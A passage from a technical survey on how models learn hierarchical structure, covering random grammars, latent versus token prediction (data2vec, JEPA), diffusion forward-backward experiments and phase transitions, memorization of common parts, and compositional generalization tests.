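The four-token grammar shows how the trace fades. After the opening pair ca, the second latent is A or B with probability 1/2 each. After bb, it is B or C. As context vectors over A, B and C, these are (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2, 1/2), which are 0.71 apart. If the target is the third token, the vectors over a, b and c are (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), and the distance falls to 0.35. The random choice of rule blurs the difference, since A and B can both produce a pair that starts with a. A learner needs about four times as many examples to detect a difference half as large. (This grammar is too shallow for the learner to benefit. It has to find A,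 B and C before it can use them as targets, and by then there are no more latents to find.)

In a deeper grammar, the same blurring happens at every level between the latent and the token. Suppose a learner of the larger grammar, with $v=16$, $m=4$, $s=2$ and $L=4$, has found the level-2 latents and must now group pairs of them. Five rules separate the pair above tokens 1 to 8 from token 9, so the learner needs about $vm^5$, or 16,384, examples if token 9 is the target. Only three rules separate the pair from the level-2 latent above tokens 9 to 12, so about $vm^3$, or 1,024, examples are enough if that latent is the target. The distance is three rules at every level if the target is on the same level as the strings to be grouped.

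### Climbing the tree one level at a time

Korchinski and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm called Iterative Latent Clustering. It starts with the visible tokens and repeats four steps:

1. Divide each sequence into strings of $s$ neighboring symbols.
2. For each distinct string, count how often each symbol appears at a fixed place in a *cousin* string, which has the same grandparent but a different parent. The frequencies are the string's estimated context vector.
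3. Sort the context vectors into $v$ groups, for example with k-means.
4. Replace every string by the label of its group.

The labels form a shorter sequence, which the next round treats as tokens. In the larger grammar, 16 tokens become 8 labels, then 4, then 2. All three rounds use the same training examples, and each sorts 64 pairs into 16 groups.

The data requirement follows from comparing two distances. In a sample of $P$ examples, each of the $vm$ valid strings appears about $P/(vm)$ times in a given position, so its estimated context vector is off by about $\sqrt{vm/P}$. The true context vectors of different latents are typically about $\sqrt{1-f}/m$ apart. The two distances are equal when

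$$P \simeq \frac{v\,m^3}{1-f}.$$

This holds at every level because the latents at any level follow a Random Hierarchy Model with the same $v$, $m$ and $s$ but fewer levels. In the larger grammar, 1,024 examples contain each pair about 16 times in a given position. The typical error (0.25) then exceeds the typical separation (0.22), so reliable grouping takes several times more data.

The paper proves a version of this result under three assumptions:

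- All valid strings on a level are about equally common.
- The context vectors of different latents are at least a constant times $\sqrt{1-f}/m$ apart.
- The clustering method finds the right groups whenever every estimate is within an eighth of the minimum separation from its true value.

The algorithm then recovers every latent below the root, up to the choice of labels, with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

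$$P \ge C\left(vm + \frac{v m^3}{1-f}\right)\log\frac{Lvm}{\delta}.$$

The constant $C$ doesn't depend on $v$, $m$ or $L$. Depth appears only inside the logarithm, because a deeper tree has more context vectors that could be unusually inaccurate by chance. Errors don't build up from level to level, because if one round finds all the right groups, the next round works with the exact latents.

The second assumption, which remains unproved, is the least secure. If it holds, the advantage over token targets grows quickly with depth. For grammars with the same $v$, $m$ and $s$ as the larger grammar, the estimates without constants and logarithms are:

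| Depth $L$ | Tokens per string | Predicting tokens, $v m^{L+1}$ | Predicting latents, $v m^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16,384 | 1,024 |
| 6 | 64 | 262,144 | 1,024 |
| 8 | 256 | 4,194,304 | 1,024 |

### Three tests on random grammars

Korchinski and colleagues tested the prediction with the clustering algorithm itself and with two kinds of neural network. In each case they varied the number of synonyms $m$, recorded how many examples gave 50% accuracy, and fitted a power of $m$:

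| Method | Depth | Fitted exponent | Prediction for latent targets | Prediction for token targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering with k-means | 5 | 3.1 ± 0.3 | 3 | 6 |
| Stacked network | 4 | 2.9 (+0.4, −0.3) | 3 | 5 |
| data2vec | 4 | 2.8 (+0.3, −0.4) | 3 | 5 |

The ranges cover two standard deviations. All three include 3 and lie far from the exponent for tokens.

The stacked network is a neural version of the algorithm, with one module for each level of latents below the root. The first part of a module takes a string and predicts the symbols in its cousin strings. The second part turns these predictions into a label, using a loss that favors the same label for similar predictions and different labels for dissimilar ones. The labels become the input to the next module. Unlike k-means, the network works without being given the number of latents in advance, and it had enough labels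 to give each synonym its own. The fit excludes the smallest $m$, which the researchers considered too small for the scaling law to apply. Including it gives an exponent of 2.71 ± 0.15.

This network also provides the most direct test of depth. With $m=8$, the amount of data it needed stayed about the same as the depth rose from 3 to 7. The scaling with $m$ also held when no gradients passed between modules, so that each level learned only from its own losses. However, the network has the tree's shape built in, and its modules follow the algorithm's steps. Its success shows that gradient descent can carry out the procedure, but not that an ordinary network would discover it.

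*data2vec* (Baevski, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a single training method for speech, images and text. It uses two copies of a network, a student and a teacher. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's. The student receives an input with some positions masked, while the teacher receives the complete input. At each masked position, the student predicts the average of the teacher's activations over its last few layers. Korchinski and colleagues applied the text version to random grammars, using a standard transformer without a built-in tree.

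Korchinski and colleagues argue that this method learns the latents one level at a time, even though the levels are not built into it. At first, the teacher's activations mainly reflect the token at each position, so the student is in effect predicting tokens. This is enough to find the level-1 latents with about $vm^3$ examples. As the teacher's weights follow the student's, its activations come to encode the level-1 latents too. Predicting these allows the student to find the level-2 latents, and so on. This argument is less secure than the theorem about clustering because it treats the teacher's continuous updates as separate phases and assumes that gradient descent picks up any correlation that rises above the sampling noise.

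The activations support it. The researchers measured how much the activations changed when they swapped all the strings on one level for synonyms, and compared this with the change when they replaced the whole input with an unrelated one. Their *synonym clustering score* is positive when the synonyms change the activations less. The score stayed near zero for the root, which can't be learned from the strings alone. For all three levels below the root, it rose from zero along the same curve when plotted against the number of training examples divided by $vm^3$. In a diffusion U-Net, by contrast, higher levels emerge only with much larger training sets.

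To isolate the effect of the target, the researchers compared data2vec with their masked-token transformer, which had the same architecture and masking rate. The masked-token model's data requirement grew as $vm^{L+1}$, or $vm^5$ at this depth, compared with $vm^3$ for data2vec. This is good evidence that the target matters, but we can't infer from it how many times less data data2vec needs in a given grammar. The networks received fresh strings at every step, so more examples also meant longer training, and the constants in front of the two scaling laws aren't comparable. For data2vec, the $m^3$ scaling also held with fixed training sets that the network saw repeatedly.

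### The gap is between tokens and latents

In this theory, next-token prediction and denoising share the same main inefficiency. With token targets, the predicted exponent of $m$ for the highest latents is $L+1$ or $2L-1$, depending on the network and the task. Both exponents grow with depth, while the exponent for latent prediction stays at 3. Like data2vec, a masked diffusion model reads a partly hidden input, but it predicts tokens, as an autoregressive model does.

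Latent prediction doesn't fully replace either kind of model, because it learns representations and doesn't generate data by itself. On a random grammar, generating data would be an easy step to add, since the clustering algorithm could pick a top-level string it has seen and expand it using the groups it has found. But data2vec outputs activations, not tokens or token probabilities, so using it to generate text would require a decoder or an additional token loss.

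The theory also shares the Random Hierarchy Model's simplifications, including its fixed tree and lack of recursion. If a learner also had to find the boundaries between parts, a mistake at one level could corrupt the labels that the next level uses as targets. The proof rules out such mistakes by requiring every group to be correct.

Korchinski and colleagues also conclude that explicitly stacking latent predictors, as LeCun proposed in a hierarchical version of JEPA, is largely redundant because data2vec already learns several levels. Shi, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models*, nevertheless report gains on coding and multi-step reasoning from adding a higher-level latent to a language model. But they added it for a different purpose, to reduce the errors that accumulate when a model predicts many of its own future states in a row. Data2vec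 doesn't have this problem because it fills in masked positions directly.

### Evidence from real text

Korchinski and colleagues proposed testing their prediction on real text by training data2vec and a next-token model with the same architecture on text collections of different sizes. They expect the models to differ sharply with little data and to learn similar representations with plenty. They didn't run this experiment, and no one else appears to have published it, but several related studies show how latent prediction behaves on text.

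Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, adapted an image version of JEPA to text and trained it without any token loss. They compared it with BERT, a standard masked-token model, using the same three million English sentences. BERT classified film reviews as positive or negative with 81.9% accuracy, while the JEPA model scored 50.0%, which is chance. In classifying the logical relation between two sentences, BERT scored 59.7% and the JEPA model scored 33.3%, which is also chance. In a separate experiment that followed training more closely, the network's activations *collapsed* with all five random seeds, meaning that nearly all inputs produced activations pointing in the same direction.

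Dinh and Vo attribute the collapse to averaging. If the word to be predicted could be "tea", "coffee" or "milk", a network trained with squared error has to predict the average of their representations. It can make this easier by giving different words similar representations, which destroys the information it is supposed to learn. The problem is less severe for image patches because their surroundings usually leave fewer possibilities.

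Averaging is harmless in the grammar theory because Korchinski and colleagues assume that different mixtures of symbols have clearly different averages. For example, the average of A and B differs from the average of B and C. Their transformer had enough activations to represent these differences easily, with 2,048 per position for 16 symbols. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, but even its large version has only 1,024 activations per position, too few for a linear code to give every possible mixture a different average. The assumption could still hold for the mixtures that actually occur in text, but the experiments on small grammars don't test this.

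Collapse isn't inevitable on text. Baevski and colleagues found that data2vec outperformed a comparable masked-token model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Their method normalizes the teacher's activations before averaging them over layers, partly to prevent collapse, and Dinh and Vo didn't try to optimize their own recipe for text. Le, Pelloin and colleagues (2026), in *Pantagruel*, also trained a later version of data2vec on French Wikipedia without collapse. They then added a masked-token loss and compared the results with an existing masked-token model, CamemBERT, which was also trained on Wikipedia but used a different tokenizer:

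| Task (score, higher is better) | Latents only | Latents and tokens | Tokens only (CamemBERT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | 87.3 | 88.9 | 86.8 |
| Logical relation between sentences | 77.9 | 78.4 | 76.9 |
| Question answering | 45.8 | 47.3 | 47.1 |
| Finding phrases with the same referent | 65.4 | 67.8 | 69.2 |
| Distinguishing senses of a verb | 29.4 | 43.3 | 49.4 |

Latent prediction was competitive on tasks about whole sentences but much worse on tasks that required fine distinctions between words. The token loss closed most of the gap on verb senses.

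*Predict and Reconstruct* (Boukhari, 2026) found even less difference in usefulness on English text. It compared a masked-token model with a version that had an added latent loss, both trained on Wikipedia with the same compute. With the latent loss, the activations contained less information about individual tokens, but simple classifiers trained on them were about equally accurate (67.6% against 68.7% on sentiment, for example). The training was short and both models were weak, so larger differences might appear at greater scale.

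Latent losses can also improve models that generate text. Dinh and Vo cite an experiment on an autoregressive model that translated descriptions into search patterns. Accuracy was 57.3% with only a token loss, 70.4% with both losses and zero with only a latent loss. In *DLLM-JEPA*, Nam (2026) added a latent loss while fine-tuning the masked diffusion model LLaDA. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose by an average of 1.8 percentage points in the more stable of two training setups. In that setup, the input had 10% of its tokens masked, and the latent target was a summary of a copy with 90% masked. Predicting a summary of a more heavily masked copy is quite different from inferring a hidden part of the text, so this result provides little evidence for or against the grammar theory.

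In *Context-level Language Modeling by Learning Predictive Context Embeddings*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained autoregressive models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict a representation of the next several tokens as well as the next token. These models used their training data more efficiently than models trained only to predict the next token. This is consistent with the theory, but the theory predicts that the reduction in data needed grows with the depth of the structure learned, and a constant reduction would produce similar results.

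Another theory suggests that latent prediction should help less on text. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) analyzed linear models of data containing both useful features and irrelevant noise. It found that latent prediction is preferable when the noise is large, because reconstruction also has to reproduce the noise, and that reconstruction is preferable when the noise is small. Le and colleagues use this to explain their results, arguing that latent prediction has less to gain on text than on speech because text has little low-level noise. This theory is about ignoring noise, while the earlier one is about learning deep structure from less data. Measuring performance at several training set sizes, as Korchinski and colleagues proposed, would show whether latent prediction reduces the data needed to learn deep structure in real language.

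## Do real images and text show the hierarchy that the theory predicts?

Researchers build the tree into random grammars, but they cannot look up the hidden symbols behind a photograph or an encyclopedia article, so tests on real data have to be indirect. The most developed test is the *forward-backward experiment*, which uses a trained diffusion model to measure structure in the data. The experimenter adds a chosen amount of noise to an image or text, lets the model remove the noise, and compares the result with the original. The result is almost identical to the original after a little noise and unrelated to it after the maximum amount. If the data are hierarchical, the changes at intermediate noise levels should follow a pattern that the theory can calculate.

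### Passing probabilities up and down the tree

Suppose we again mask the two middle tokens of cabb. This leaves c??b, which can be filled in three equally likely ways: caab, cabb and ccab. In caab the latent B has changed to A, and in ccab both latents have changed, from AB to CA.

Belief propagation finds such probabilities without listing every valid string. It first works upward from the tokens. The pair c? must be ca or cc, so the first latent is A or C with probability 1/2 each. The pair ?b must be ab or bb, so the second latent is A or B. The algorithm then works downward. The upper rules allow AA, AB and CA but not CB, so the probability that the first latent is A rises from 1/2 to 2/3. In a deeper tree, the upward pass continues to the root before the downward pass begins.

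Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, used this algorithm to calculate what an ideal diffusion model would do to strings from the Random Hierarchy Model. They also derived a formula for a simplified kind of noise. At noise level $\epsilon$, each token's true symbol keeps a probability of $1-\epsilon$, and the remaining $\epsilon$ spreads evenly over all $v$ symbols. The true symbol therefore starts with probability $p_0 = 1-\epsilon+\epsilon/v$. Averaged over random rules, the upward pass turns the probability at one level into the probability at the next:

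$$p_{\ell+1} = \frac{p_\ell^s + f'\,\frac{m-1}{mv-1}\,(1-p_\ell^s)}{p_\ell^s + f'\,(1-p_\ell^s)}.$$

The term $p_\ell^s$ is the probability that all $s$ children are right. If any child is wrong, the children form some other string. The rules allow a fraction $f' = (mv-1)/(v^s-1)$ of these other strings, which is nearly the same as $f$. Of the $mv-1$ other valid strings, $m-1$ are synonyms that still lead to the right parent.

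For the larger grammar, with $v=16$, $m=4$ and $s=2$, the formula gives these probabilities for the true symbol:

| Noise level $\epsilon$ | Token | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 10, in a deeper tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

A random guess would be right with probability 0.06. At a noise level of 0.7, each token gives weak evidence, but the evidence accumulates toward the root, whereas at 0.9 it fades. The critical level is 0.8, where the chance of recovering the root changes more abruptly in deeper trees. Physicists call such a change a *phase transition*.

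The transition exists because the rules allow the algorithm to correct errors. If one child is wrong, the mistake goes unnoticed only when the resulting string is valid, which has a probability of about $f$. Since any of the $s$ children can be wrong, each level multiplies a small error rate by about $sf$. In the larger grammar this factor is 1/2, so small errors shrink on the way up. When $sf$ exceeds 1, they grow, and any amount of noise makes the root of a deep enough tree unrecoverable. The four-token grammar allows too many pairs for this error correction, so it would have no critical noise level even if we made the tree deeper.

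Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart ran belief propagation on a grammar with $v=32$, $m=8$, $s=2$ and $L=10$. The probability that the root stayed unchanged dropped sharply at the transition, while the probabilities for tokens and low-level latents declined smoothly. Beyond the transition, a low-level symbol was more likely than the root to stay unchanged. The theory thus predicts that a sample whose class has changed can still contain parts of the original.

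### Photographs that change class

Sclocchi and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, with a diffusion model that receives no class labels. When they added a little noise to a photograph and had the model remove it, only details such as a leopard's eyes changed. With more noise, the class changed too, but parts of the old picture often remained. In one case, a dog became a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears. In another, a car became a sofa whose armrests had the shape of the car's headlights.

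To measure this, they used the layers of an image classifier, ConvNeXt, as a substitute for the hidden levels. Its early layers respond to simple local features and its late layers to whole objects. For 10,000 images, they compared each layer's activations for the original and the regenerated image. About halfway to pure noise, the similarity of the classifier's final outputs dropped sharply. Early-layer activations changed gradually, and after the class had changed they were the most similar of all. Belief propagation gives the same reversal for grammars. ResNet classifiers also showed this pattern on images.

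The substitute also worked on strings generated by a grammar, where the levels are known. The researchers trained a seven-layer convolutional network to classify strings from a grammar with $v=16$, $m=4$, $s=2$ and $L=7$. They then regenerated strings by belief propagation and compared activations layer by layer. The layers' curves again crossed near the transition.

The sudden change of class is the weakest part of this evidence, because data without a tree structure can also produce it. When data form a few well-separated clusters, for example, a noisy point stops belonging clearly to one cluster within a narrow range of noise levels. The survival of simple features is more specific to hierarchical data. Sclocchi and colleagues report that cluster models can't reproduce their main observations.

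### Changes that come in chunks

A tree also predicts which tokens change together. If a high-level latent changes, all the tokens under it are likely to change, while a different choice of rule at the bottom affects only one small group. Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, turned this into a measurement. They set $\sigma_i = 1$ if token $i$ changes and $\sigma_i = -1$ if it doesn't, and calculate the covariance of these values over many runs that start from the same datum:

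$$C_{ij} = \langle \sigma_i \sigma_j \rangle - \langle \sigma_i \rangle \langle \sigma_j \rangle.$$

After averaging over starting data, they summarize the covariances in one number, the *susceptibility*:

$$\chi = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}}{\sum_i C_{ii}}.$$

The quantity $\chi$ measures roughly how many tokens change as a block. In the example c??b, the second token changes in one of the three equally likely results and the third token in two of them. Whenever the second changes, the third does too. For this string and mask pattern, $\chi$ is 1.5. It would be 1 if the two tokens changed independently with the same probabilities, and 2 if they always changed together.

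On random grammars, the blocks are largest at the phase transition. Near the critical noise level, the evidence in the tokens barely favors one outcome over the other. In the larger grammar, the distance between $p_\ell$ and the critical value of 0.25 grows by a factor of only about 1.36 per level. The closer the noise is to the critical level, the more levels it takes until the latents are either nearly certain or nearly unknown. High-level latents then change in some runs and stay the same in others, and each change rewrites a long stretch of tokens. In an infinitely deep tree, the typical block length $\xi$ grows without limit:

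$$\xi \sim |\epsilon - \epsilon^*|^{-\nu},$$

where $\epsilon^*$ is the critical level and $\nu$ depends on $v$, $m$ and $s$. With less noise, only small parts change. With more, so little of the original remains that its structure no longer ties the changes together.

Sclocchi and colleagues checked this calculation on strings of 512 tokens and found close agreement. When they replaced the simplified noise with ordinary masking, the peak came with about 30% of the tokens masked, which is also where the root could no longer be recovered.

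The experiment on real text used MDLM, a masked diffusion model, to fill in masked tokens in 300 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens each, with 50 random sets of masks for each passage and masking fraction. In a passage about a Korean War battle, masking 10% of the tokens changed only a few isolated words. With 50% masked, "the weather was hot" became "the border was secure", but the passage still described North Korean attacks. With 90% masked, the passage was about an archaeological site instead. On average, the range over which changes were correlated grew to 7 or 8 tokens at about 60% masking and then shrank. The susceptibility peaked at the same masking fraction.

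The image experiment used 344 ImageNet pictures, with 128 runs per picture at each noise level. Each picture was divided into a grid of 7 by 7 patches, and each patch was described by its activations in CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The susceptibility peaked at 60% to 70% of the way to pure noise, where the class also changed. At the peak, the correlation between patches faded slowly with distance, roughly as a power law across the whole grid.

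These peaks count as successful predictions because the theory came from grammars and the peaks appeared in unrelated data. But a peak in passages of a single length doesn't prove a phase transition. If text had a true transition, the blocks at the peak should keep growing as the passages get longer, and blocks of 7 or 8 tokens are shorter than many sentences. The results also depend on what the model has learned about text. A masked diffusion model that hadn't learned how paragraphs fit together would produce only short blocks, even if real paragraphs had deep structure.

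### Could the power spectrum explain it?

Any image is a sum of waves, from slow changes in brightness across the whole picture (low frequencies) to fine texture (high frequencies). In photographs, the power of these waves falls steeply as the frequency rises. Gaussian noise has the same power at every frequency, so it hides the fine detail first. A diffusion model that removes the noise therefore recovers the coarse layout first and then adds detail, much as an autoregressive model adds tokens to a text. Dieleman's *Diffusion is spectral autoregression* (2024) presents this view, which does not require hidden symbols, and *DCTdiff* (2024) gives a mathematical proof of the correspondence.

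The argument is easy to make exact for a random field whose waves are independent and have a power of $\kappa^{-a}$ at frequency $\kappa$. With noise of size $\sigma_t$, the ratio of signal to noise is

$$\mathrm{SNR}(\kappa, t) = \frac{\kappa^{-a}}{\sigma_t^2},$$

so the model can recover frequencies up to about $\kappa^* = \sigma_t^{-2/a}$ and has to invent the rest. For $a=2$, doubling the noise halves the highest frequency that survives.

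In their later study, Sclocchi and colleagues used this field as a control. Its values are correlated over long distances, as in an image, but it has no tree structure. When they ran the forward-backward experiment on it, the changed regions grew steadily up to the maximum noise level instead of peaking at an intermediate one. Long-range correlations and a falling power spectrum are therefore not enough to produce the observed pattern. The spectral explanation also doesn't apply to masked text, because every token is equally likely to be masked, so masking doesn't preferentially remove fine detail.

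The control doesn't rule out data with many clusters but no levels inside them. At the noise level where the cluster survives in about half of the runs, tokens throughout the datum would change together in some runs and stay the same in others. At maximum noise, the cluster would almost always change, so this shared variation would nearly vanish. Such data would therefore also produce a peak at intermediate noise. Unlike in the experiments, the correlations wouldn't fade with distance, but a mixture with ordinary local correlations inside each cluster might come close. A control of this kind for masked text would greatly strengthen the case for a tree.

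The spectrum probably does explain part of the ImageNet result. Broad areas of color survive heavy noise, and the early layers of a classifier respond to color. This could account for some of the similarity that remains after the class changes, as when a leopard turned into a butterfly with the same colors and black spots. The spectrum has a harder time explaining why a dog's paws survived. Sclocchi and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary, because the spectral account describes geometry and the hierarchical account describes the parts of objects.

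The order in which a diffusion model generates frequencies also depends on the noise that its designer chose. *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2025) asks whether a model could generate all frequencies at the same rate, or fine detail before coarse layout. A coarse-to-fine order in the output is therefore weak evidence about how the data are built.

### Learning local structure before global structure

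The grammar theory also predicts that during training a model should learn to produce coherent short pieces before long ones, because learning high-level latents takes more data. Favero and colleagues tested this on MD4, a masked diffusion model for text with about 165 million parameters. They trained it for one pass through OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with about 10 billion tokens, and generated about a million tokens at each of several stages of training.

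After 100 million training tokens, the output was a jumble of words. After a billion, short phrases made sense but whole sentences didn't. After 10 billion, a sample opened with someone walking around at the beginning of winter and ended, a few clauses later, with a game against Juventus. It was grammatical for longer stretches but still far from a coherent story.

The correlations between generated tokens show the same progression. They were no larger than chance would produce until the model had been trained on about 70 million tokens, then grew and extended over increasingly long distances. The researchers found the same trend when they measured how well a piece of generated text fits contexts of different lengths.

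For images, the researchers trained a U-Net with attention layers and about 120 million parameters on 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet pictures. At each stage of training, they generated 10,000 images and passed them through ResNet-18, a trained classifier. They compared the activations with those for real photographs, using a measure that is zero when the two distributions match. The early layers' statistics approached those of real images first, and the deeper layers followed in order. The samples changed from textures to vague areas of color, then to object-like parts that didn't fit together, and finally to realistic scenes.

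A diffusion model learns details first and the class last during training, but it generates in the opposite order, fixing the class while the image is still noisy and adding the details last. The spectral account explains only the order in generation, so the training results are additional evidence for the grammar theory.

However, these results could also arise in data without a tree structure. Correlations between distant tokens are weaker, so a model needs more data to detect them, whatever their origin. Autoregressive models trained on Shakespeare and Wikipedia also learn to use longer contexts as their data grow. The results on text and images do show that the order of learning seen in random grammars also occurs outside small artificial data sets.

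### Local patches and copied examples

A diffusion model could also produce new, plausible images by combining small patches from its training set, without representing much of the image's overall structure. Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli developed a theory of this kind for convolutional diffusion models in 2024. In the larger grammar, a generator that had learned only the valid pairs would almost never produce a valid string. Diffusion models trained on enough strings from random grammars produce valid strings much more often, so they must coordinate distant parts of each string.

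The patch and hierarchy explanations may describe different stages of learning from real images. The half-trained ImageNet model produced images whose parts looked right but didn't fit together, much as a model that combines patches would. The theory of random grammars predicts such a stage for any model that has learned the lower rules but not the upper ones. Combining patches alone explains the fully trained model less convincingly, because its attention layers connect distant regions.

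Copying whole training examples is a more serious concern, because copied images would show global structure even if the model had not learned it. In the study of early stopping, Favero and colleagues tested for copying by training models with about half a billion parameters on between 2,048 and 16,384 small photographs from CIFAR-10. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. As on random grammars, all the models improved before they began to copy, and copying started later in proportion to the size of the training set. When training on 16,384 images was stopped just before copying began, the model generated good images and no copies.

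A second experiment used two models trained on 2,048 celebrity photographs each, with no photograph in common. Early in training, the models generated nearly identical faces when they started from the same noise. As in the grammar experiments, they diverged only once they began to copy their training images, so what they had learned before then must have come from regularities that the two sets shared.

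Favero and colleagues explain the delay with a simplified model of learning. To copy an example, the denoiser has to learn to pull everything in a small region around that example toward it. Each of $P$ examples makes up $1/P$ of the training data, so learning the pull toward any one of them takes a number of steps proportional to $P$. Features of the whole distribution appear in many examples, so the time to learn them doesn't depend on $P$. In the experiments, when copying began depended on the number of training steps, even when the researchers changed how many examples the network saw in each step.

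But a model can memorize parts without copying any whole example. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, studied this on grammars with $v=6$, $m=4$, $s=2$ and $L=4$. At one level of the tree, some rules were much more common than others. The training set contained 20,000 different strings out of 6.4 billion valid ones. To detect copied parts, the researchers looked at the strings of tokens that a given rule produced. If the training set contains a fraction $q$ of all the valid ones, an honest generator will reproduce these with probability $q$ by chance. If a fraction $r$ of the generated ones appear in the training set, the excess is

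$$\lambda = \frac{r - q}{1 - q}.$$

For example, if the training set covers 40% of the valid strings and 55% of the generated ones appear in it, $\lambda$ is 0.25, which means the model behaves as if it copied a training string a quarter of the time.

This excess rose before the models copied any whole strings, and it rose fastest for the common rules. The first training strings that the models copied in full were also made of common parts, even though every string occurred only once in the training set. Early in this phase, the models produced common parts too often and rare ones too seldom. Models trained on celebrity photographs did the same. After image quality peaked, but before copying became widespread, the most common attributes appeared more and more often in the generated faces.

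A low rate of complete copies therefore doesn't show that a model has learned rules, because it may be assembling memorized pieces. This would be hard to notice in ordinary images because nobody has a list of their valid parts. In these experiments, stopping training when the loss on unseen data began to rise usually avoided the overproduction, but the margin could be small. The forward-backward studies used models trained on much larger collections, where copying should start later, but they didn't measure the copying of parts. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues leave open whether next-token models also memorize common parts first.

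### Does any of this require diffusion?

The phase transition doesn't depend on how a model learned the data. On random grammars, Sclocchi and colleagues also skipped the gradual denoising and sampled the finished string directly from belief propagation's probabilities. The correlations and the susceptibility were the same. The pattern is a property of the data and the corruption, so any model that gave the right probabilities for the missing tokens would reproduce it. An ideal autoregressive model determines those probabilities too. A peak in the changes made by a masked diffusion model is therefore evidence about text, but it doesn't show that diffusion finds structure that next-token prediction misses.

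In the autoregressive version of the forward-backward experiment, one cuts off the end of a generated text, lets the model write a new ending, and checks what has changed. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) describes this procedure and the diffusion version with one theory. There, a *critical window* is a short stretch of the generation process that decides some feature of the output.

Suppose that we start with a story about a cat, and that the model also writes stories about dogs and about ships. Cutting off enough of the story may erase the difference between cats and dogs while leaving it clear that the story is about a pet. The theorem makes this precise with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It requires two conditions on the damaged stories. Those about cats must be within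 $\epsilon$ of those about pets in general, and those about pets must be at least $1-\epsilon^2$ away from all others. The regenerated stories then follow the distribution of pet stories to within

$$\epsilon\left(1 + \frac{\max(1, W)}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $W$ is the total probability of the other stories divided by that of the pet stories. (Here $\epsilon$ is a tolerance and no longer a noise level.) The proof uses only the fact that each step of corruption acts on the result of the previous step and adds no new information about the original. It therefore covers Gaussian noise, masks and truncation alike.

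Sudden decisions are also common in autoregressive models. Li and colleagues first tested the theory on Llama-3.1-8B with five sentences in which it had to choose between two words, such as "Pirate" and "Ninja". They cut its answers at different points and had it finish them again, 10,000 times in all. The probability of getting the same answers jumped exactly where the model wrote each choice. They then cut written solutions to reasoning problems from seven benchmarks. On a mathematics benchmark, moving the cut by one step changed the probability of reaching the same answer by more than 50 percentage points in 42% of Llama's solutions, 30% of Phi-3's and 17% of Qwen-2.5's.

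Li and colleagues also speculate that autoregressive models may be able to learn more complex hierarchies than diffusion models, because the autoregressive hierarchies can have more levels. One generation can pass through several windows, each of which narrows the possibilities further, and together these windows form a tree. For diffusion on certain mixtures of Gaussian clusters, they show that the depth of this tree hardly grows with the dimension of the data, because Gaussian noise shrinks all the distances between clusters at the same rate. In an autoregressive model, the depth can grow in proportion to the length of the text.

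The tree in this argument has five levels because the model writes the five sentences one after another, not because they follow a grammar of that depth. The choice between a pirate and a ninja has nothing to do with the later choice between a dog and a cat. Li and colleagues prove that the order of corruption can impose almost any hierarchy on the same data. They show that masking the tokens in any fixed order gives a tree as deep as the string is long, so this depth isn't specific to left-to-right order. Their bounds for diffusion concern Gaussian clusters, and they leave the Random Hierarchy Model to future work.

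The theory also does not cover how a model learns its distribution, which is what the speculation is about. Random grammars are a counterexample to any simple link between windows and learning. In the calculations of Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart, only the root changes abruptly, while the low-level latents change smoothly and have no sharp window. Yet diffusion models trained on enough strings learn the rules at those low levels, and learn them first.

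## Which model better recombines familiar attributes?

The forward-backward experiments test for structure already present in the training data. Other experiments withhold some combinations of attributes from training and test whether the model can still produce them, an ability called *compositional generalization*. For example, a model trained on large red triangles and large blue circles might have to draw a large blue triangle.

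The training loss doesn't determine how a model will do on such a test. The network receives a label, such as "large, blue, triangle", and learns to draw matching images. If that label never occurs in training, it contributes nothing to the loss, so a network could fit its training data perfectly and still draw anything when given the label. Success depends on how the network extends what it has learned to unseen labels, and networks with equally good losses may do this differently. On a random grammar, by contrast, a model that has learned the true distribution produces new valid strings automatically.

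### Learning to draw a small blue triangle

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, designed the test that much of the later work uses. Each image shows a circle or a triangle that is red or blue and large or small. They trained a diffusion U-Net on only four of the eight combinations: the large red circle and the three that differ from it in one attribute. Three of the missing combinations, such as the large blue triangle, differ from the nearest training combination in one attribute, and the fourth, the small blue triangle, differs in two.

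To score the images, they trained three classifiers, called *probes*, to recognize shape, color and size. An image's score is the product of the probabilities that the probes assign to the requested shape, color and size.

The model learned the four training combinations first. After about 20 passes through the data, it could draw the combinations one change away from these, and after about 40 passes it rather suddenly learned to draw the small blue triangle. Color had delayed this, because three of the four training combinations were red.

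Okawa and colleagues explain the delay by the need to have several abilities at once. Suppose that a model learns each of $n$ abilities independently, with probability $p$ at every step. The probability that it has all of them after $t$ steps is

$$P(n) = \big(1-(1-p)^t\big)^n.$$

With $p = 0.05$, a model has a given ability after 14 steps with probability 0.51 and all three with probability 0.13. The probability reaches 0.9 after 45 steps for one ability and after 66 steps for all three. New combinations therefore appear later than individual abilities, but the delay grows only logarithmically with the number of abilities.

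The rise looks sudden partly because the score multiplies the three probes' results, and an average would have risen more smoothly. The product is still the more sensible measure, because a red triangle is the wrong answer to a request for a blue one.

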